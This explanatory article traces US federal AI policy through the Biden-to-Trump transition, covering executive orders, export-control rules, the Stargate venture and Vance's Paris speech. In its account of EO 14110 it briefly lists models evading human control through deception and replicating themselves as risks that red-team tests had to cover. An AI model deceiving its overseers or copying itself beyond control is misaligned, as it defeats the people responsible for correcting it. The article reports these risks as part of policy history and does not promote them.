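# US AI policy from Biden to Trump, November 2024 to March 2025

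## Biden's AI policy in November 2024 and the team Trump chose

Federal policy on artificial intelligence in the United States passed from Joe Biden's administration to Donald Trump's between the election of 5 November 2024 and the end of March 2025. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so most of this policy was based on presidential orders and the work federal agencies had done under them. Trump revoked the main order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and in February the White House asked the public what the plan should contain. During the same weeks, Stargate, a private data-centre venture, was announced, and Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's aims in a speech in Paris.

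Some of these actions changed the law, while others changed only the government's stated goals. To tell them apart, readers need to know what an executive order is.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but the power is an accepted part of the office (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution grants or Congress has delegated. It cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and it cannot place a duty on a private company unless a statute lets the president do so. For this reason, the legal fight over Biden's order centered on a single law from 1950.

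Presidents can quickly issue and revoke executive orders without a vote in Congress. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

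Revoking an executive order cancels its instructions to agencies but does not automatically undo the work they have done. Published guidance stands until the agency withdraws it. A new administration normally has to go through public notice and comment to repeal a final regulation that an agency issued under its own statutory authority. The practical effect of revoking an order therefore depends on how far agencies have got in carrying it out.

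### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed EO 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. At 110 pages, it was the longest executive order in history, according to Cameron Kerry's one-year review for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Nearly all of it addressed the government itself. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, begins with eight principles, including safety testing, competition, workers' rights, privacy and "equity and civil rights", and then gives agencies tasks with deadlines.

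The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools to test whether a model would help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Agencies that oversee power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make those systems fail. Other parts of the order covered the government's own use of AI. They led to guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that sets rules for how agencies use and buy AI, which Kerry thought was perhaps the order's most important product.

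Section 4.2 was different because it applied to private companies. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

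A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the government about its training plans and the security around them. It also had to report who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. Until NIST finished its guidance, those results had to cover biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could replicate itself.

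The order used computing power as a proxy for danger, since nobody can tell in advance which models will be dangerous. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. The Secretary of Commerce could revise all these thresholds.

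### The Defense Production Act

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era statute that empowers the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. In its proposed reporting rule, published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department said that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and security software were already building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know who was developing the most capable models, whether those models were reliable and hard to attack, and what an adversary might do with them.

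Republicans in Congress objected to this use of the DPA. At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace called it executive overreach and "quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general who took the same view. She argued that the law exists to secure critical goods in a war or a temporary emergency, and that because AI is neither, the new power had no natural end. In *Chilson Testimony*, written evidence to the House Oversight Committee, Chilson (2024) argued that the order had a sound legal basis for governing the government's own use of AI, but not for imposing obligations on companies.

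Another Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, feared a slide towards "a permission based approval process", as Axios (2023) reported. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, replied that the department saw it as "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan was right on that narrower point, because nothing in section 4.2 let the government block or delay a model. Biden also relied on Title VII of the DPA, which covers information, rather than Title I, which the legal publication Lawfare calls the statute's core compulsion power. Mace's question was harder to answer, because a test of whether a model can copy itself is not obviously a study of the defence industry, and the Commerce Department needed several paragraphs to connect the two. The revocation in January 2025 ended the dispute before any court settled it.

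### What was finished by the election

A week before the vote, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 actions due in the order's first year. This was the administration's assessment of its own work, and many of the actions were reports, plans or pilot projects, but much of the work was substantive. NIST had published its frameworks, and the AI Safety Institute, the unit within NIST that tests advanced models, had signed testing agreements with two leading developers. Agencies had hired more than 250 AI specialists. The health department had finalised a rule requiring transparency about the algorithms in certified health-record software, the kind of measure that remains in place after an executive order ends. A national security memorandum on AI had followed in October.

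The reporting duty was in a more awkward state. Commerce had sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it believed were developing or planning such models, and they had answered with test results, training plans and details of their clusters. What did not yet exist was a standing system. The September proposal would have created one:

- Companies would notify Commerce every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that they had under way or planned within six months.
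- Commerce would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
- A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, exceeded the thresholds, and that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election. The summary in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, was based on a copy dated 15 November and still listed the rule as proposed. Commerce never finalised it.

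A second rule in the same position would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who used their machines to train the most powerful models. The White House (2024) had presented it as a draft that January, and it relied on emergency economic powers rather than the DPA.

The order's one significant demand on AI developers was also its least secure part. Repeal would remove the instruction to collect reports, and no final regulation existed to keep the reports coming. The DPA would remain in force, as would an older order that delegates the president's information-gathering power to Commerce, so a later administration could ask for the same information again without going to Congress.

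### The promise to repeal it

Trump began promising to "cancel" the order soon after Biden signed it. The pledge then went into the party platform, which a Republican committee approved on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates adopted a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The Republican Party (2024) covered it in two sentences. The party promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and in its place offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The campaign did not respond when reporters asked for details.

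The complaint about innovation came mostly from the technology industry. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order created "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators". The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the regulation of "math, FLOPs and R&D", referring to the computing thresholds. His partner Marc Andreessen worried that the United States would hold itself back while China raced ahead, and Vance told a Senate hearing that premature rules would entrench the leading companies, Fortune (2024) reported. Adam Thierer objected instead to the method, saying in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not make AI law by decree.

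Szabo's version is hard to reconcile with the reporting duty, which applied to at most 15 companies, none of them small. It makes more sense as a worry about what the order might lead to. Fixed thresholds cover more firms as computing gets cheaper, and voluntary guidance can become binding. The order directed officials to take steps towards making some of the infrastructure guidelines mandatory.

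The ideological charge was vaguer, and its most likely target was the order's principle on equity, which committed the administration to fighting discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and health care. Fortune (2025) connected the platform's language with Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI" that reflects liberal biases. But the equity principle guided agencies' approach to civil-rights law and set no rule for the opinions a chatbot could express.

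Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, defended the order, telling TIME that repeal would "feel like going back to ground zero". Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, summed up Trump's message as "You're on your own", because repeal would end provisions meant to protect people from biased automated decisions. Fields-Meyer also asked how national security safeguards could count as radical liberal ideas. In a June 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over moving as fast as possible. The survey is evidence of support for caution in general, but weak evidence of support for this order, which most voters had probably never heard of.

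Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios (2024) that agencies had spent a year working out the details and that it would make no sense for whoever won the election to start from scratch. Axios expected most of the order to be carried out before the next president took office.

The parties were also closer on AI than the platform implied. Trump had signed the first executive order on AI in 2019 and another on "trustworthy" AI in government late in his term, and those policies carried over into Biden's term. The man who had done much of the work on the 2019 order was about to return to government.

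### David Sacks

On 5 December 2024 Trump named David Sacks as "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar", a new post. Sacks, then 52, was born in South Africa and grew up in the United States. He was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal in its early days, when he worked with Musk and Peter Thiel. He later founded Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and he co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. He was also a major fundraiser for Trump and close to Vance, as Bloomberg's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024) noted.

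In *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*, Trump (2024) wrote that Sacks would "guide policy" on AI and cryptocurrency and focus on "making America the clear global leader in both areas". The statement does not mention safety. Sacks would also protect free speech online, "steer us away from Big Tech bias and censorship", work on a legal framework for crypto, and lead the president's council of science advisers.

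"Czar" was a nickname, and Sacks's formal title became Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Congress had not created the post, and the Senate did not vote on his appointment. Sacks could not issue a regulation, sign an order or direct an agency on his own authority. His influence depended on his access to the president and on whether officials with legal powers were willing to follow his lead.

Sacks also kept his job at Craft, which held investments in the industries he would advise on. He could do this as a special government employee, a status that allows up to 130 days of service a year. Bloomberg reported that Sacks would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but that conflict-of-interest rules would require him to recuse himself from matters affecting his holdings. Strict recusal would leave little to do for someone advising on all of AI policy, so during 2025 the White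 House granted him ethics waivers, first for crypto and then for AI, after he had sold a large part of the relevant investments. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence in government, accused Sacks of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit.

### Michael Kratsios

Trump announced on 22 December that Michael Kratsios would direct the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. Unlike the czar's post, the directorship was created by law and requires Senate confirmation. Kratsios also became an assistant to the president, a role that does not require confirmation.

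Kratsios had already served in the first Trump White House. He joined in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer, after seven years at Thiel's investment firm, and became chief technology officer in 2019. *Michael Kratsios Nomination to Direct OSTP Sent to US Senate* (Braswell, 2025) lists among his biggest projects the American AI Initiative, a 2019 order directing agencies to prioritize AI research. The "trustworthy AI" order followed. He also helped set up a national office to coordinate federal AI work, and in 2020 he became acting head of research and engineering at the Pentagon.

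From 2021 Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares the data others use to train their models. He worked there on bringing AI pilot projects to businesses. Braswell expected, with reason, that he would see technology policy mainly through competition with other countries. Kratsios had told a San Francisco audience in December 2023 that "America must win", warning that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to dominate the world with technology and export it to undecided countries.

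Kratsios made the same argument at his Senate confirmation hearing in February 2025. He said that whoever led in AI, quantum and nuclear technology would shape the global order, and that China's progress made the matter urgent. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March by 74 votes to 25, with many Democrats voting in favour.

Kratsios was still running OSTP on 2 November 2026, according to Donovan's *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (2026). He and Sacks co-chair the council of science advisers, whose first members Trump appointed in March 2026. That September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called Sacks Trump's top adviser on AI. On 2 October, Scripps News' *Jay Clayton set to be tapped as administration's new AI czar* (2026) reported that Trump would probably give the czar's role to Clayton, the director of national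 intelligence.

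## Biden's last measures and Trump's first orders, January 2025

While Trump was assembling this team, the Biden administration issued a rule on chip exports and an order on data centres in its last full week. Trump signed two orders on AI policy in his first four days in office. EO 14110 ended on his first day, but both of Biden's January measures outlasted it by months.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

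On 13 January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, released its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier chip controls had targeted China and a handful of other countries, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The new rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and set out who could get one easily and who was exempt.

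The answer depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The rule's text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, divides foreign countries into three groups:

- **Eighteen partners**, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there needed no licence if they signed a one-time certificate. Among other things, they promised not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models.
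- **China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.** Commerce would normally refuse a licence.
- **All other countries.** Commerce would normally approve licences until the country reached a fixed limit, and refuse them after that.

The limit for each country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" from 2025 to 2027. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,832. The limit therefore allowed each country roughly 49,900 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) rounds this to 50,000 and notes that the limit applied equally to Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. A government could double its allowance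 by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

Two exceptions loosened the national limit. A buyer could import 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and those chips did not count towards the national total. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for their own allowances. If its government had an agreement with the United States, a company from a capped country could have the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027, more than six times the national limit.

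Approved companies from the United States and the 18 partners could build in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside that group and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The security standards banned windows in the core server areas and required either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The national limit therefore mattered most for large buyers that could not or would not meet those conditions.

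The rule also introduced export controls on AI model weights, the first of their kind according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that they covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. EO 14110 used the same threshold. Commerce would normally refuse to let such weights go to companies based outside the United States and the 18 partners, even if a foreign developer had trained the model abroad on controlled chips.

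Open models were exempt. If matching the best open model took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would rise to that higher figure. The rule also did not stop people abroad from using a closed model over the internet, because that does not require sending them the weights.

BIS issued all this as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, and they had another eight months to meet some of the security standards. The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), says the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also left Trump's officials to decide whether companies would have to comply at all.

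### The objections and the rule's long end

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as it came out, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The company argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat, partly because it controlled technology already found in gaming PCs.

Officials made the opposite case in the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that the great majority of chip orders, especially those from universities and hospitals, were below the 1,700-chip level and would now move faster. They also argued that clear terms for trusted buyers would help ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and that the limits would make smuggling to China harder.

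This answers the complaint about paperwork better than the one about competition. Chip makers earn a great deal from very large orders, and a country that has used up its allowance has a reason to look for another supplier. Not all of the industry agreed with Nvidia. *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the AI developer Anthropic sent to Commerce in April 2025, "strongly supports" the rule and calls it essential to competing with China and curbing smuggling. The two companies also had different commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips abroad, while Anthropic uses chips and competes with Chinese developers.

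On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued mainly that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The department promised "a much simpler rule", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It kept chip controls, and on the same day issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

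The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told enforcement staff to ignore it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule "remains legally in effect". It also found that the decision to stop enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

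A replacement for the Diffusion Rule was slow to arrive. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule came on 19 November 2026, 22 months after the rule first took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls over chips made abroad with American technology.

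The new rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries, and has no worldwide system of national limits. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

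BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule also restores older licence requirements for some countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies there. It restricts far fewer countries than Biden's system, though whether it is simpler is debatable.

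### Executive Order 14141

The day after releasing the Diffusion Rule, Biden signed an order on building AI data centres in the United States. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) offered developers federal land, with conditions. The Departments of Defense and Energy each had until 28 February to find at least three sites, if possible. They would invite bids by 31 March and name the winners by 30 June. The leases would set a target of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

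The developers would pay all costs, including environmental reviews, new power lines and market-rate rent. They would also have to supply enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. This was stricter than the common practice of matching a year's total consumption, because solar power bought at noon could not count towards demand at midnight. Clean power included nuclear power, and gas or coal plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

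The security conditions resembled parts of EO 14110, but companies would accept them by contract in exchange for land. Developers would have to protect model weights to government standards, disclose their investors and sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate the models they built or ran on the site. Companies that did not want these terms could build on private land.

Trump did not revoke EO 14141 on 20 January, although the orders he revoked that day included one Biden had signed on 16 January. He revoked EO 14141 on 23 July 2025, in a new order on speeding up permits for data centres. The new order still offered federal land but dropped the clean-power requirement and allowed gas and coal power.

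### Executive Order 14148

Trump revoked EO 14110 within hours of taking office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) cancels 78 Biden orders and memoranda, on subjects from Covid-19 to Arctic drilling, and lists EO 14110 as item (ggg) in section 2. The order's opening attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but it gives no reason for ending the AI order and does not repeat the Republican platform's complaints about it.

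The immediate legal effect of Trump's order was to end Biden's instructions to agencies, including the one to collect reports from developers of the largest models. Section 3 required the heads of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had already done under the 78 cancelled documents, and to take steps to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". They also had 45 days, until 6 March, to propose more Biden orders for repeal.

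A separate clause required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including his October 2024 memorandum on AI, and to recommend, also by 6 March, which to rescind. Such memoranda are presidential directives to defence, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies.

Trump had to report the revocation to Congress because EO 14110 had amended a 2015 order in which Barack Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act require presidents to report to Congress on their use of emergency powers. On 17 March, eight weeks after the revocation, Trump reported it in a letter to the Speaker of the House. He added that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect", so the government kept its power to block the property of hackers abroad.

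### Executive Order 14179

On 23 January Trump issued his own AI order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Biden's EO 14110. Its one-sentence policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The phrase "human flourishing" came from the Republican Party platform. The order also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears only once, in the title of Biden's revoked order.

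EO 14148 revoked EO 14110 on 20 January, three days before Trump signed EO 14179. Many accounts wrongly credit the revocation to EO 14179, whose wording is misleading. Its opening section states that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", and a later section is headed "Implementation of Order Revocation". But no clause in it revokes anything, and it refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Biden's instructions therefore stopped applying on 20 January, and EO 14179 governed what happened to the work already done under them.

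The order set three tasks:

- **A plan.** Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser had 180 days to send Trump an action plan for achieving AI dominance.
- **A review.** The same three officials had to examine at once all policies, regulations and other actions taken under EO 14110 and identify any that might stand in the way. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind them. If that took time, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.
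- **New rules for government AI.** OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

The review in EO 14179 partly duplicated the one in EO 14148, but it moved the AI work from general policy staff to the people Trump had chosen to handle it. Agencies could act only "consistent with applicable law", so they still had to follow the usual procedure to repeal finished regulations. The order's immediate effect was to give officials a new goal and deadlines for carrying it out, but it did not by itself relieve any company of a legal duty.

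### What ended, what went under review and what stood

| Measure | Position at the end of January 2025 | Later fate |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 | Ended on 20 January | EO 14179 set a new policy in its place |
| Agency actions under EO 14110 | Under review | Varied by agency; Commerce never finalised its reporting rule for developers |
| OMB memoranda on using and buying AI | Awaiting revision, due 24 March | OMB replaced both in April 2025 |
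| National security memorandum on AI | Under review, with recommendations due 6 March | Unclear |
| AI Diffusion Rule | In effect, with compliance due on 15 May | Commerce dropped enforcement in May 2025 and repealed most of the rule in November 2026 |
| EO 14141 | In force | Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 |

The OMB memoranda changed less than the order's language might suggest. The first, M-24-10 of March 2024, required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI systems and apply minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The second, M-24-18, covered agencies' purchases of AI. OMB could not rescind them without replacing them, because two earlier statutes also required guidance on agencies' use of AI.

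The replacement memos, M-25-21 and M-25-22, came out on 3 April 2025, ten days late. They kept the chief AI officers, the published lists of AI uses and the principle of extra safeguards for risky uses, including testing before deployment and human oversight. They merged the two categories of risk into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year to comply. They also told agencies to favour American AI products. Civil-rights protections lost the most, because the memos dropped the specific duties to check for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

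It is harder to establish whether Trump kept the national security memorandum, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024 to speed up defence and intelligence agencies' use of AI and set limits on it. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Neither of Trump's January orders revoked the memorandum, and EO 14141, which cited it, remained in force until July. The national security adviser's recommendations were due to the president in March but did not have to be published, so the passing of the deadline does not show what Trump decided.

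## Stargate, the Paris speech and the AI Safety Institute, January to March 2025

On 21 January, between his two orders that month, Trump announced Stargate, a private venture to build AI data centres in the United States. He made the announcement, which had no legal force, at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank; and Larry Ellison of the cloud-computing company Oracle.

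### Stargate

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists four initial investors: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Masayoshi Son became chairman. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

OpenAI wrote that the new company, Stargate, "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". Both sums were plans, and the partners had yet to finalise their agreements with one another. Trump made the investment sound firmer. Just Security quotes him promising "$500 billion at least" and more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately".

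None of the money came from the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *What to know about the Stargate AI infrastructure announcement*. Trump offered faster permits instead. He had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, and he said at the event that he would "help a lot through emergency declarations", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* (2025). Two days later he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he could personally approve power plants built beside data centres, Utility Dive reported. Such help might matter for later sites, but it cannot explain the first one, in Abilene, Texas, where builders had begun clearing land in May 2024, while Biden was president.

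Elon Musk attacked the project within hours. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X, adding that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman replied that this was "wrong, as you surely know" (CNBC, quoted by TipRanks). *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025), a Bloomberg report republished by Data Center Knowledge, treated the quarrel as an early rift inside the White House, because Musk was then running the administration's cost-cutting drive. Musk also owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and had long feuded with Altman. Trump dismissed the criticism, saying of Musk, "He hates one of the people in the deal" (Fortune, 2025).

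### What the companies had built by late 2026

Abilene is the only Stargate site in the United States known to be running. Oracle, which owns the chips there, said on 10 September 2026 that OpenAI had six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks the site through satellite images and company filings, puts the cost of that capacity at $23.4 billion. Epoch estimates from the pace of earlier construction that the last two buildings were working by 1 November, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts and $31.2 billion.

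After almost two years, the finished part of Stargate's flagship site had cost roughly 5% of the announced total, and less than a third of the $100 billion that the partners had said they would start deploying immediately. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out money already spent on unfinished sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way in April at six more sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. Together with Abilene, they would have more than nine gigawatts of capacity, about the peak demand of New York City. Most were due to be completed at the end of 2028. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter that the largest of the Texas sites, in Shackelford County, received a state permit in November 2026 for 620 gas engines to power it.

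The joint venture made less progress than the buildings. More than a year after the White House event, it had hired no staff and was developing no data centres, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued for months over who would control what. OpenAI turned to leasing capacity through separate deals and now describes Stargate as an "umbrella" for its computing strategy, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026).

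In April 2026, OpenAI nonetheless announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing ten gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that "securing" means signing contracts, and only a few hundred megawatts were running at the time. The original announcement had set the goal in dollars and did not mention gigawatts. In August, OpenAI also leased a ten-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026).

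Musk was therefore wrong if he meant that nothing would get built, but he was closer to right about the venture Trump announced, which never became a company with $500 billion to spend.

### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a far lower price. Investors began to doubt that AI needed so much hardware, and on 27 January, six days after the Stargate event, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The fall wiped out about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in American history up to then. Trump called R1 "a wake-up call" for American industry, but said cheaper methods would save American companies money too. Opponents of chip export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Dario Amodei, the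 head of Anthropic, defended the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that R1 was roughly what any good laboratory could have built by then as costs fell, that DeepSeek had relied on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them bought before Washington closed gaps in the rules, and that the next generation of models would need millions. DeepSeek's own founder had said the company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money. This supports Amodei's view that the controls hurt, but doesn't show that they would keep China behind. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the controls, as it did in the debate over the Diffusion Rule.

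### Vance in Paris

Vance gave the administration's first full account of its AI policy on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. This was the third in a series of international meetings that Britain had started in 2023 with a summit on AI safety. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he began, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). His subject was "AI opportunity", and he made four points:

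1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for censorship.
4. The administration would keep AI "pro-worker", so that it raised productivity and created jobs.

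The first and third points repeated EO 14179, signed less than three weeks earlier. Vance aimed the second largely at his hosts. He criticised the European Union's rules on online content and its data-protection law, the GDPR, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a three-way rift opening over AI.

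Vance did want government to act in one area, promising to safeguard American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to close off adversaries' routes to obtaining them. He named no measure, and the administration had not yet decided what to do with the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had written partly for this purpose. Its later record on keeping computing power from adversaries was mixed. It blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to satisfy earlier controls, in April 2025 and allowed them again under licence that summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200.

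Near the end of the speech, Vance qualified his opening. Earlier he had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Now he said his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", "but focus matters". He did not say which concerns he would keep. This qualification left room for a policy on dangerous models without committing the administration to one.

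### Do large firms want safety rules?

In the speech, Vance told the leaders in the room that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

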